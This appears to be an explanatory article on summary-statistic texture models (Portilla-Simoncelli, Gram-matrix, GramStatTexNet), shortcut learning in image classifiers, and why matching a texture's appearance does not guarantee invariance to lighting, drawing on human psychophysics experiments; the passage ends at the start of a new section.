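# Shortcut Reliance in Vision Models and Whether Matching Surface Statistics Implies Invariance

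## What texture, invariance and shortcut mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a class, such as "cat" or "gravel". Some classifiers reach the right answer with a rule that relies on a pattern found with the class in their training pictures but not necessarily elsewhere. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and surface texture is one of the cues they have examined as a possible basis for it. Researchers of human vision have also studied texture since the early 1960s, mostly because it seems possible to describe it with statistics. Both lines of work face the difficulty that a statistical description may reproduce how a surface looks in one photograph but miss whatever lets a viewer recognise that surface in another.

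A piece of rough bark looks fairly even under diffuse light from above. Under a lamp at the side, every ridge has a bright flank and a dark one, and the cracks fill with shadow. Photographs taken under the two lights differ at nearly every pixel, yet most people would say at once that they show the same material. Balas and Conlin (2015), in *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, measured how well people do this. Thirteen students saw a greyscale patch of a surface for a quarter of a second, then chose which of two further patches showed the same surface. The wrong choice was always a lookalike with roughly the same brightness, contrast and grain. When the light differed between the first patch and its match, the students were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 97.2% when the two pictures were identical and 50% for guessing. Both patches came from the same spot,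 so the students could have matched one particular pit or fibre. A later experiment used patches from separate parts of the surface, with the second turned by 45 degrees, and twelve new observers still scored 92%.

### Texture and its statistics

Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex*, use "visual texture" for image regions filled with repeated elements, usually with some randomness in the elements' position and size. Their examples are leaves, pebbles and bark. They also cite Lettvin's remark that a leaf has form while an arbor has leaf-texture, so whether something counts as texture depends partly on how many copies of it there are and how closely they are packed.

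*Textures as Probes of Visual Processing* (Victor, Conte and Chubb, 2017) gives a stricter definition, in which one picture of a texture represents a large collection of possible pictures. An average over one sufficiently large picture must equal the average at a single point across all the pictures in the collection. Photographs of faces fail this condition because their upper halves differ systematically from their lower halves.

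The averages in that definition are summary statistics. A summary statistic is a number that comes from pooling a measurement over an image, so that it keeps no record of where anything was. Write *I(x)* for the brightness at position *x* in an image of *N* pixels. Two of the plainest summary statistics are

*m* = (1/*N*) Σ *I(x)*  and  *C(d)* = (1/*N*) Σ *I(x)* *I(x + d)*,

where each sum runs over all positions. The mean *m* is first-order, since it looks at one point at a time. *C(d)* is second-order: it multiplies the brightness at two points a distance *d* apart and averages the products. A row of pixels that reads 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has the same mean as a row that reads 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0, namely one half. The average product of neighbours tells them apart, however. It is 0 for the fine stripes and one quarter for the coarse ones, if the end of each row joins up with its beginning. Texture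 models use richer measurements than raw brightness, but they pool them in the same way.

Bela Julesz, who founded this line of study in 1962, proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if enough of their statistics agree. In 1973 he and his co-workers suggested that first- and second-order statistics were enough, but by 1981 he had given up the idea because of counterexamples (Yellott, 1993, *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*). In these, people noticed features such as whether dots lined up or whether a small figure was closed, even though the second-order statistics agreed. Yellott pointed out that most of the published counterexamples had matching statistics only in the limit of infinitely large images, and he supplied exact ones. He also proved that the third-order statistics of a finite image determine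 the whole image except for its position, so a third-order version of the conjecture is trivially true, because two pictures that share all those statistics are the same picture. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, hypothesized more loosely that there is some set of statistics such that textures which agree on them look the same under fixed viewing conditions.

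The Portilla-Simoncelli model, a candidate set of image statistics, seems to capture much of what people mean by "texture". *Textures vs Non-Textures* compared 500 natural images with *synthetic* versions, each made by adjusting random noise until it had the same statistics as the original. The more closely the synthetic version resembled its original, the more readily people judged the original to be a texture.

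### Invariance is always to something

Julesz's hypothesis concerns pictures compared under one set of viewing conditions. It does not cover two photographs of the same surface under different lamps. Describing that case requires the concept of invariance. A response is invariant to a property of the scene if it stays the same when that property changes.

A claim of invariance should name the property that varies. Shifting either row of pixels above by one place changes neither its mean *m* nor *C(d)*, because both are averages over the row, so both are invariant to position. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the mean and quadruples *C(d)*, so neither is invariant to overall brightness, though the ratio *C(d)*/*m*² is. Moving the lamp to the side of a rough surface generally changes the ratio too, because the light and dark flanks of the ridges make a new pattern. Rotation, scale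 and viewpoint are further examples, and a measurement that is invariant to one of these changes may not be invariant to another. Some titles in the field name the change, as *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* does.

Invariance is a demanding standard for a brain or a network, and much of the evidence concerns a weaker property, tolerance. Let *f(s, c)* be the response to surface *s* under condition *c*. Invariance requires *f(s, c₁)* = *f(s, c₂)*. Tolerance requires only that *f(s, c₁)* be closer to *f(s, c₂)* than to the response to any other surface in the comparison. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* uses "tolerant" because the property comes in degrees, and *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* treats "transformation-tolerant recognition"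 as the more precise name for what most people call invariant recognition. Usage remains loose. Balas and Conlin have "invariant" in their title, but their criterion for a good set of statistics is that pictures of one texture in different light be more alike than pictures of different textures, which is tolerance.

The difference matters in practice because tolerance depends on the other surfaces in the comparison. Bark seen under two lamps is easy to distinguish from polished steel but much harder to distinguish from the bark of a related tree. The 91.5% in the matching experiment therefore means more because the wrong choices were lookalikes.

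A response can also be invariant simply because it never changes. A meter with a stuck needle gives the same reading under any light and for any surface. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a milder case, called excessive invariance, in which a network ignores nearly every feature that a person would use to classify the image. A useful response must vary with the material but stay constant when only the light changes.

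### Networks, layers and channels

A vision network also turns an image into numbers, but its designers do not choose the measurements one by one. Training does that.

The basic part of a convolutional network is a filter, a small grid of weights, such as three by three. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, for instance a dark-to-light edge. These sums form a grid called a feature map, and one filter with its map makes up a channel. A layer consists of many channels, often hundreds. The network usually sets negative values in the maps to zero, and the next layer then applies its own filters to all the maps. Between some layers, the network also shrinks the maps by keeping one number for each small neighbourhood. Each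 number in a late layer therefore depends on a large area of the image and on combinations of simpler patterns. A last stage converts these numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts all the weights, over many labelled photographs, until the scores mostly agree with the labels.

Because the same filter is applied at every position, a pattern that moves across the image produces the same values elsewhere in the map, and the map's average hardly changes. This average is a summary statistic of the channel. The average product of two channels is also a summary statistic, and Gram-matrix texture models are built from these products. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) write it as a sum over positions in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*,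 much like *C(d)* above but with learned features in place of pixels. The architecture therefore provides a fair amount of tolerance to position, but nothing comparable for the direction of light. If a network's response to bark stays the same when the lamp moves, that stability must come from training.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. Each layer then updates every list by mixing in the lists of the other patches, in proportions that the network computes from the lists themselves. This step, called attention, can combine information from opposite corners of a picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters needs many layers to do so.

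### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons and whose first layer connects to every pixel separately, without sliding filters. In all the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

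At least three rules fit those training pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same arrangement would not show which rule a network uses. Moving the shapes shows whether it relies on location, and varying their size shows whether it relies on the pixel count. The researchers note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

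By definition, whether a rule is a shortcut doesn't depend on how simple it is. Counting white pixels is a very simple rule, but it would not be a shortcut if moons were smaller than stars in every picture anyone wanted to classify. Some shortcuts are far from obvious. Geirhos and colleagues mention that networks use fine patterns in photographs that people can barely see. They do hold that networks learn whichever solution is easiest for them, but that is a claim about where shortcuts come from, and what is easy for a network depends on its architecture and training.

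The definition also depends on someone's intentions. The same researchers admit that which rule counts as the proper one depends on who is judging. Suppose a factory sorts tiles under one fixed lamp. A rule that works only under that lamp is good enough for the factory, but it becomes a shortcut if the task is to recognise the tiles in ordinary rooms.

### The two questions

Two questions follow, one about texture models and one about trained networks.

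A model that matches the appearance of a surface may not capture what stays the same when the light changes. A synthetic image of bark may look right next to its source, but the source is a single photograph taken with the lamp in one place. For a given model, experiments can determine whether the statistics that made the copy convincing can also be used to recognize the same bark when it is lit from overhead and from the side.

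A trained network may classify images correctly by using an invariant feature or by surface matching, which means classifying an image by how closely its statistics resemble those of stored examples, whatever in the scene produced them. Suppose a network is trained on pictures of every material under two lamps in different positions, and it identifies bark correctly under both. Some response inside the network may stay the same for bark wherever the light comes from. Or its weights may in effect store two sets of statistics for bark, one per lamp, and the network may match each new picture to the nearest set. Accuracy under the two lamps would be the same either way. Testing with a lamp in a third position might distinguish the two explanations, but not if the new statistics happened to be close to one of the stored sets.

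## How summary-statistic texture models work and how well they match appearance

A texture model consists of a list of summary statistics and a procedure for making new pictures that share them. If a new picture matches a photograph of bark on every statistic but doesn't look like bark, the list leaves out something people see. Most research on matching appearance uses one of two models. Portilla and Simoncelli designed the statistics in their model by hand, whereas the Gram-matrix model takes its statistics from a network trained to recognise objects.

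### The Portilla-Simoncelli model

The Portilla-Simoncelli (P-S) model first separates a greyscale picture into 16 maps, one for each combination of four scales and four orientations. For a photograph of bark, one map might hold the fine vertical grain and another the broad diagonal cracks. Two more maps hold the detail that is too fine or too coarse for these 16. Adding all the maps together restores the picture, so this step loses no information.

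Each value in a map is a complex number because the model applies its filters in pairs, with one filter responding best to a line and the other to an edge. If their responses at a point are *a* and *b*, the magnitude is √(*a*² + *b*²), which measures how much structure of the filters' scale and orientation lies near that point. The phase is the angle whose tangent is *b*/*a*, and it depends on whether the structure is a line or an edge and exactly where it lies. For example, if *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the magnitude is 5 and the phase is about 53 degrees. Moving the filters slightly might change the responses to 4 and 3, which leaves the magnitude at 5 but changes the phase to about 37 degrees.

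The model loses information when it averages. In its usual configuration, it keeps 710 averages in four families. Portilla and Simoncelli chose these partly by trial and error. They synthesised many textures, looked at what had gone wrong, and added statistics that fixed it. For each family, they also showed textures that come out worse without it, so the evidence that each family is necessary rests on visual inspection of chosen examples.

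Seventeen of the numbers describe the distribution of brightness. They include the mean, the variance, the darkest and brightest values, the skewness (whether the extreme values are mostly bright or mostly dark) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). Some come from blurred copies of the picture. Without these numbers, a dark surface with a few bright specks can turn into an evenly mottled grey one.

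Another 125 numbers are local autocorrelations. These are the *C(d)* averages, the mean product of brightness at two points a distance *d* apart, for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. The shifts form a seven-by-seven grid of 49, but opposite shifts give the same average, which leaves 25 distinct values. The model computes these 25 on five versions of the picture, each more blurred and smaller than the last, so three pixels span more of the surface each time. If the model omits the autocorrelations, stripes and repeating patterns lose their regularity.

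The largest family consists of 472 correlations between magnitudes. Four hundred compare a magnitude map with a shifted copy of itself, 24 compare two orientations at one scale, and 48 compare one scale with the next coarser one. An edge in a photograph raises the magnitudes at several scales in the same place, and a long edge raises them along a row of neighbouring places. Random noise can have the same contrast at every scale and orientation, but that contrast is scattered independently. Without the magnitude correlations, the synthetic picture therefore looks more like such noise, and its edges, corners and clumps break up.

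The last 96 numbers relate the phases at neighbouring scales. Simply multiplying the responses at two scales and averaging would give roughly zero, since the finer response oscillates twice as fast across the picture. The model gets round this by doubling the phase of the coarser response first. Let *x* be the distance from some feature and *θ* the phase that belongs to the feature itself: 0 degrees for a bright line, 180 for a dark line, and plus or minus 90 for an edge, depending on which side is brighter. The coarse filter's phase at *x* is *θ* + *ωx*, where *ω* is the rate of its oscillation, and the fine filter's phase is *θ* + 2*ωx*. Then

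2(*θ* + *ωx*) − (*θ* + 2*ωx*) = *θ*,

whatever *x* is. The average keeps the kind of feature and discards its position. When the model leaves this family out, lines and edges become harder to tell apart, gradual shading goes wrong, and surfaces lose some of their relief. Reproducing the shading in one photograph is of course a different matter from recognising the surface under another lamp, for which Balas and Conlin found the P-S statistics insufficient.

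To make a synthetic texture, the program starts from random noise, splits it into maps, and alters the maps from coarse to fine until their statistics match the source's. It then reassembles the picture and corrects the brightness of the pixels. Each correction upsets some of the others, so the program repeats the cycle many times. It usually converges, though this isn't guaranteed. Balas (2012), in *Contrast Negation and Texture Synthesis Differentially Disrupt Natural Texture Appearance*, ran 50 cycles on each of 16 textures, by which point the average brightness had almost stopped changing and the statistics closely matched the source's. None of the other model settings he tried was consistently better than the defaults.

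### The Gram-matrix model

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed filters with VGG-19, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They also replaced the four families with a single kind of statistic. At a given layer, let *F_ip* be the value of channel *i* at position *p*, and let *M* be the number of positions. The statistic for channels *i* and *j* is

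*G_ij* = (1/*M*) Σ *F_ip* *F_jp*,

where the sum runs over all positions. The table of these values for every pair of channels is the layer's Gram matrix. Gatys and colleagues write it as a plain sum and divide by *M* later, when they compare two images, which comes to the same thing.

Take two channels and four positions. Channel 1 has the values 2, 0, 2, 0 and channel 2 has the values 1, 0, 3, 0. Then

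*G₁₁* = (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2,

*G₂₂* = (1 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 2.5,

*G₁₂* = (2 + 0 + 6 + 0)/4 = 2.

Reordering the positions as third, first, fourth, second changes channel 1 to 2, 2, 0, 0 and channel 2 to 3, 1, 0, 0. The products are the same four numbers in a new order, so all three entries of the Gram matrix stay the same. If we instead start from the original order and shuffle only channel 2, to 0, 3, 0, 1, both channel means, *G₁₁* and *G₂₂* stay the same, but *G₁₂* falls to 0 because the two features no longer occur together. The Gram matrix thus records which features occur together but not where.

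The synthetic pictures contain structure even though the average ignores position, because each value in a feature map depends on a patch of the image, and the patch is large in deeper layers. Whatever arrangement the filters detect inside a patch is preserved. Gatys and colleagues showed this by running the model on an ordinary photograph rather than a texture. Small regions came out intact but in the wrong places, and these regions were larger when the model included deeper layers.

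Synthesis again begins with noise, which the program passes through the network. It measures how far each Gram matrix is from the source's, then works backwards through the network to find how each pixel should change to reduce the squared differences. It repeats this until the differences are small. When the program matched only the lowest layer, the result looked much like noise with the right amount of contrast at each scale. When it matched all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer (the fourth point at which the network shrinks its maps), Gatys and colleagues, judging by eye, found the synthesized versions of complex natural textures almost indistinguishable from their sources. The model did poorly on very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls, and it failed altogether when the same architecture had random weights instead of trained ones.

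One of their source images had a small yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box appeared near the same corner in the synthetic versions, although a statistic that discards position shouldn't preserve its location. When they inspected the network's maps, they found that some channels respond strongly only along the border, and so carry information about where the border is. They suggested, without testing it, that this might come from the zeros that the network adds around its maps before filtering. Because of these border responses, Gram matrices computed in practice retain slightly more information about position than the formula suggests.

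Gatys and colleagues also tested whether a Gram matrix retains the information a network needs to name objects. They trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum for each class, on the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of test photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Averaging over positions therefore preserves nearly all the information needed to name the object. Such networks could classify by surface statistics, but the new classifier's success doesn't establish that the original network relies on them.

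Researchers soon used the Gram matrix for other purposes, including style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another. This can produce test images that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Researchers have also adapted the synthesis procedure to match a network's activations directly, without averaging them, and call the resulting images model metamers.

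### How many statistics are too many

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *Image Quality Assessment* that the P-S model uses 710 statistics, the Gram-matrix model uses about 306,000, and their own model, which matches only the mean of each channel, uses 1,475.

The Gram-matrix count is so large because it grows with the square of the number of channels. A layer with *N* channels has *N*(*N* + 1)/2 distinct entries, since *G_ij* equals *G_ji*. Five layers with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels give 305,888. Counts differ between papers because researchers include different layers. Gatys and colleagues' full version has about 852,000 statistics, and they got almost the same quality from a version with 177,000. The P-S count also depends on the version, and 710 is for greyscale pictures.

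These numbers matter in relation to the number of pixels, because each statistic that a synthetic picture must match is an equation and each pixel value is an unknown. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and their mean must be 3. The pixels could be 3 and 3, 1 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 6. If the mean of their squares must also be 10, the pixels can only be 2 and 4, in either order. No further statistic that ignores position could separate those two pictures.

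A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, far fewer than the 306,000 Gram-matrix statistics. Ding and colleagues conclude that the source is probably the only picture that matches all of these statistics. If so, the model indirectly describes one photograph, much as Yellott's third-order statistics do, rather than a texture in the sense of a large collection of pictures. The synthetic pictures would differ from the source, and from each other, only because the program stops at a picture that it can't improve by small changes.

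As further evidence, Ding and colleagues cite work by Ivan Ustyuzhaninov and co-workers, who produced convincing textures using a single layer of random filters and a large enough set of statistics. This result is much easier to explain if a large enough set of almost any measurements tightly constrains the image than if texture quality depends entirely on trained features.

The number of statistics may overstate how tightly they constrain the image, because many may be redundant. Gatys and colleagues compressed their channels until about 10,000 statistics remained and saw little loss of quality, so 306,000 statistics could amount to far fewer independent constraints. Still, a model that reproduces the look of a surface with 710 statistics has probably captured something general about it, whereas a model with more statistics than pixels may succeed because its output is partly a copy of the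 original.

The model with 1,475 means avoids the problem. It still works reasonably well because the network sets negative values to zero. A balanced filter's responses would otherwise average about zero for any picture, but setting the negative responses to zero makes the mean reflect how strongly the feature occurs. Ding and colleagues judged the quality of the model's textures to be between that of P-S and the Gram-matrix model, based on three examples they inspected themselves.

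### Asking people to find the odd one out

In a stricter test of an appearance match, observers try to detect the synthetic picture. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, used an oddity task. Three texture patches appear at once, two original and one synthetic or the reverse, and the observer picks the odd one. Someone who can't see any difference will be right a third of the time. An advantage of the task is that observers don't need to be told what "synthetic" looks like.

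The experiment used 12 natural textures and two ways of viewing them. In the "parafoveal" condition the patches appeared briefly, a little away from the centre of gaze. In the "inspection" condition the observers could move their eyes and look straight at each patch. The outcome depended heavily on the viewing:

| Model | Textures matched, parafoveal | Textures matched, inspection |
|---|---|---|
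| P-S | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Gram-matrix (VGG-19) | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

A synthetic patch matched the original if observers could not tell them apart. When observers saw the patches briefly in peripheral vision, the P-S model, with a few hundred hand-picked statistics, did about as well as the Gram-matrix model, which uses many thousands from a network. They differed by one texture in 12, which is too little to favor either model. When observers could inspect the patches, however, the P-S model no longer matched seven of the 11 textures it had matched before, while the Gram-matrix model failed on only one of its earlier matches.

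Wallis and colleagues also tested a version of the Gram-matrix model that also matches the power spectrum, which is the amount of contrast at every scale and orientation across the whole picture. This improved the match for two of the three textures that the Gram-matrix model had failed on under inspection, both of which had strongly repeating patterns. That makes sense because an average of products at single positions cannot capture a repeat that spans more than one patch of a feature map, whereas the power spectrum contains the autocorrelation at every distance. None of the models could match the third texture under inspection.

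We can't tell from the experiment whether the Gram-matrix model did better under inspection because its features are closer to those that people use or because it has so many more of them. Ding and colleagues' counting argument gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. An appearance match is also a null result, so more trials or more practised observers might reveal differences that these observers missed.

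Balas ran a harder version of the same test on the P-S model. Thirteen observers saw four patches and had to find the oddball, which was either one original among synthetic patches or one synthetic patch among originals. All four patches came from different places, so comparing individual specks didn't help, and Balas had equalised their brightness distributions. Observers could look for as long as they liked, and took about two and a half seconds on average. Half the textures were photographs of fruit and vegetables, and half were details from abstract paintings.

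The observers were more accurate with the fruit and vegetables than with the paintings. Reversing light and dark in all four patches lowered their accuracy for the fruit and vegetables but had much less effect for the paintings. Because the reversal treats original and synthetic patches alike, the cues the observers used to tell them apart must depend on light and dark being the right way round, at least for real materials. Balas suggests that they used cues to material properties such as gloss, translucency and roughness, which the paintings lack.

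He also found that with fruit and vegetables, one original among synthetic patches was easier to spot than one synthetic patch among originals, while the reverse was true with the paintings. He favors the explanation that synthesis makes patches of a natural material more alike, so an original stands out against a uniform background. But he concedes that the originals might instead contain some feature that people notice at once and that synthesis removes.

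In a second experiment, 11 new observers had to find an oddball patch with light and dark reversed in an array made entirely of either original or synthetic textures. The task was harder with synthetic textures, so people evidently detect the reversal partly through information that the P-S statistics don't capture.

Balas's method may exaggerate the model's failings. He matched the statistics over a whole picture but showed observers circular cut-outs from its quarters, and he equalised the brightness of each cut-out after synthesis. Neither step preserves the match exactly. The main conclusion doesn't depend on his method, however, because the P-S model's four matches out of 12 under inspection agree with his results.

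All of these experiments used pictures that the researchers had chosen as textures. *Textures vs Non-Textures* compared 500 natural images, including non-textures, with their P-S versions. The correlation between how textural people judged a picture to be and how well the P-S synthesis succeeded was about 0.92. Even with such a high correlation across varied pictures, nearly every synthetic version could still have visible flaws, because the correlation measures whether synthesis worked better for more textural pictures, not whether the best versions would pass the oddity task.

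### Do Gram matrices group textures as people do?

If a texture model captures what people see, textures that people describe in the same way might also have similar statistics. In 2026, de Paolis and colleagues tested this with 12 convolutional networks, using 5,640 photographs, 120 in each of 47 classes. The classes are adjectives, such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven", that human annotators assigned to the photographs.

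For each network, the researchers computed Gram matrices at five depths and measured the distance between the matrices of every two photographs. A clustering program then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by those distances, without access to the labels. The researchers compared the groups with the human classes using mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing a photograph's group reduces uncertainty about its class. With 47 equally common classes, the maximum is log₂ 47, or about 5.55 bits. Agreement generally improved with depth, but the best result was only about 2.7 bits, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing 47 equally likely classes to seven.

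They then compared each network's best result with its Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts the activity of visual neurons and how people recognise objects. Networks with higher scores were no better at grouping textures as people do. None of the seven correlations was significant, and all were slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.26.

De Paolis and her co-workers conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained on object recognition don't usually model. This goes somewhat beyond the data. With 12 networks, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The limit of 2.7 bits also depends on comparing the matrices by plain distance, which weights every entry equally. Gatys and colleagues had trained a classifier to weight the entries, and it recovered object classes very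 well.

Grouping textures is also different from matching their appearance. A zebra's flank and a deckchair are both striped, but nobody would confuse them. A model could fail to group them and still reproduce each one perfectly. The researchers synthesised some textures and noted that some networks gave visibly better results than others, but these were only illustrations, and no observers judged them. The study does establish that the raw distance between two textures' Gram matrices is a poor guide to whether people would use the same word for both textures.

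### A Gram matrix with named parts

The P-S statistics have a known meaning but miss things that people see, while the Gram-matrix statistics miss less, but nobody can say what most of them measure. *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It splits a colour picture by scale and orientation, as the P-S model does, then treats each resulting map as a channel and computes the Gram matrix of all the channels. This gives 28,929 statistics, about a thirtieth of the 852,000 in the full version of the Gatys model. Each one can be described in words, for example as the correlation between vertical and horizontal structure at one scale and in one colour.

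Because the statistics are named, they can be removed by kind. DuTell and colleagues grouped them into families and synthesised textures with each family missing, then with each family alone. No family was enough by itself. Removing one usually did little harm, even when it held 15,336 of the statistics, so the set is highly redundant. The exception was the family that relates the unoriented residuals (the finest and coarsest detail) to the oriented maps, and removing it visibly disrupted the images.

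The 1,758 statistics most like those of Portilla and Simoncelli (P-S) correlate maps that differ in just one respect, and they preserved only the coarse identity of a texture. DuTell and colleagues infer that classical models miss the many correlations between maps that differ in several respects at once. The test isn't quite fair to the P-S model, though, because 525 of its 710 statistics compare a map with a shifted copy of itself. A Gram matrix multiplies values at the same position, so the 1,758 statistics have no direct counterpart to those 525.

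They also ranked the statistics by how well each one distinguished textures. The top 5,000 gave acceptable pictures, but a random 5,000 did better, and in some cases 1,000 random statistics were enough. Apparently the statistics that best distinguish textures are not the ones that best reproduce how a texture looks. A good synthetic picture therefore may not show that a model has found the features by which surfaces are recognised.

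The same work also bears on the counting argument. The model uses 28,929 statistics whatever the picture's size, so for colour pictures less than about 98 pixels wide the statistics outnumber the pixel values. DuTell and colleagues synthesised six textures at several sizes and compared the results with their sources using FSIM, a measure that compares two pictures point by point and equals 1 when they are identical. FSIM averaged 0.58 at 256 pixels, 0.72 at 64 and 0.85 at 16. Smaller synthetic pictures were closer to their sources, as one would expect if having more statistics than pixel values forces the picture to match its source. This evidence is only suggestive, because very small pictures have less room to differ in any case.

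DuTell and colleagues report that their model beats P-S in most of the 47 texture classes on all nine automatic quality measures. It also beats the Gatys model in most classes on six of the measures, but the Gatys model does better on the other three, which use features from trained networks. They describe their model as on par with the Gatys model.

The measures themselves are open to doubt. Several of the six compare pictures point by point, and Ding and colleagues had shown that such measures can rate a damaged copy of a photograph of grass above a fresh sample of the same grass, even though people prefer the fresh sample. They designed their own measure, DISTS, to tolerate fresh samples, and the Gatys model scores best on it in all 47 classes. But DISTS uses a network closely related to the one that supplies the Gatys model's statistics, so it is hardly a neutral test. DuTell and colleagues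 leave validation with human observers to future work. Until someone runs an oddity task on these textures, it will remain unclear how well they match the originals in appearance.

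## Why matching appearance does not guarantee invariance

Suppose an oddity task showed that a texture model matches appearance perfectly, so that nobody could tell its synthetic bark from a photograph of the bark. If the lamp lighting the bark then moved, the model's statistics would have to change because the bark would look different, even though people would still recognise it.

### Two requirements that conflict

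Write *s(x)* for the full list of statistics that a model computes from an image *x*, such as the 710 numbers of the P-S model. An appearance match is then a claim about any two images:

if *s(x)* = *s(y)*, people cannot tell *x* from *y*.

"Tell" here means tell apart as samples of texture, under stated viewing conditions. Nobody expects the pits and cracks to be in the same places. Strict invariance concerns two photographs of one surface, *x₁* under an overhead light and *x₂* under a lamp at the side:

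*s(x₁)* = *s(x₂)*.

People can tell *x₁* from *x₂*, even when the photographs show different parts of the bark, because only the side-lit one has dark flanks and shadow in the cracks. If both claims held, they could not. So no set of statistics can meet both requirements for a surface on which people can see the change of light. We can therefore conclude, without computing its statistics, that a model that passed every test of appearance would fail strict invariance.

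Portilla and Simoncelli also describe a stronger version of the appearance claim, in which two textures look the same *if and only if* their statistics agree. The one-way version allows a model to include statistics that make no visible difference. Under the two-way version, a change of light would change *s* exactly when it visibly changed the texture.

*Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* (Lieber, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that the visibility of differences in P-S statistics depends on viewing conditions. On each trial, three observers saw three pictures in quick succession and decided whether the middle one belonged with the first or the last. One of the outer pictures was noise with the source texture's contrast at each scale and orientation. The other also had the source's remaining P-S statistics, at varying strength. Observers needed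 a greater strength when the pictures were blurrier or smaller, because most of the useful information was in the fine detail. Two textures with different P-S statistics may therefore look different at arm's length and the same from across a room. Similarly, a change of light that altered only the finest shadows could be invisible at a distance, and the two requirements would then no longer conflict.

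### Tolerance and recoverability

Strict invariance is probably not a sensible requirement for a whole texture model, since people notice both the bark and the light. Tolerance is a more useful requirement, and it only requires the two pictures of bark to be relatively close in *s*. Recoverability is a separate property. It means that some readout can determine the surface from *s*, however far apart the two pictures are in *s*.

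A model can have recoverability without tolerance, meaning that its statistics are enough to identify a material but change substantially with the lighting. For example, a model might have just two statistics, grain spacing and shadow depth. Bark scores (4, 1) under an overhead light and (4, 9) under a side lamp, while gravel scores (5, 1) and (5, 9). In unweighted distance, bark under the overhead light is 8 units from bark under the side lamp but only 1 unit from gravel under the overhead light, so a program that picked the nearest match would mistake the bark for gravel. A readout that used only grain spacing would identify the material correctly in all four cases.

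The claim that a surface can be recovered from a set of statistics is weak unless it limits the readout. For example, a readout can recover the surface from Yellott's third-order statistics whenever the picture itself identifies the surface. The same is true of raw pixels, which are a poor description of a surface such as bark. The claim becomes informative when the readout must be simple, such as a weighted sum, and must work for lights or surfaces that were not used to choose the weights.

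Synthesis alone cannot test either property, because it compares a picture with its own source under one light. It is very good at showing when a set of statistics fails to capture appearance. Portilla and Simoncelli argue that a single synthetic texture that looks wrong is almost conclusive evidence that the statistics are insufficient, but that no number of good ones can prove that they suffice for every texture. They also point out that classification is a weak test of whether the statistics capture appearance. Two pictures that look different but agree on every statistic are very unlikely to appear in a test set by chance, so a model could classify hundreds of photographs correctly and still leave out something obvious to the eye.

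### Replacing photographs with synthetic textures

Synthetic textures can still provide evidence about lighting if people use them in a matching task. If nobody could tell a synthetic texture from a photograph of its source, whatever the lighting, then replacing all the photographs in the task with synthetic textures could not harm performance. So if performance does fall, the photographs must contain something that observers were using and the statistics lack. Balas and Conlin applied this reasoning to the P-S model and found that performance did fall.

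The argument works only if the photographs show separate parts of the surface, as they did in Balas and Conlin's last experiment. If they show the same spot, observers can match them by finding the same pit in both. Synthesis scatters the pits independently in each synthetic version, so it would remove that cue even if its textures were flawless.

Synthesized textures may lack information that has nothing to do with lighting, so a drop in performance with them has to be compared against a baseline. The P-S model failed to match most textures when observers could inspect them, so some drop was likely even under constant lighting. Only the additional drop when the lighting changes bears on invariance. Balas and Conlin's condition with no lighting change provides the baseline, though they included it mainly to check that synthesis had not made all the textures look alike. In the first experiment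 this was an easy check, because the correct answer was identical to the sample and observers could in principle have compared the pictures point by point.

The result would have been harder to interpret if observers had done as well with synthetic textures as with photographs. Balas and Conlin would have taken this as support for tolerance, but the task can only establish recoverability. In the example with bark and gravel, synthetic textures would preserve both the grain and the shadows. An observer who attended to the grain would do equally well with either kind of image, even though choosing by the distances between the model's own numbers would give the wrong answer. That success would be due to the observer's visual system. Equal performance would also be a null result, and a harder task or more practised observers might reveal a difference.

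Balas and Conlin's result has limited scope because they tested one model, with one choice of settings, under two kinds of lighting. Their observers saw the first patch only briefly, and longer viewing might have helped more with one kind of picture than with the other. They also note that a richer set of statistics might do better, so the result is evidence against the P-S statistics, not against summary statistics in general.

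### Two surfaces, one picture

The problems described so far come from what a particular model leaves out. Sometimes the photograph itself doesn't contain the answer, so no model could find it.

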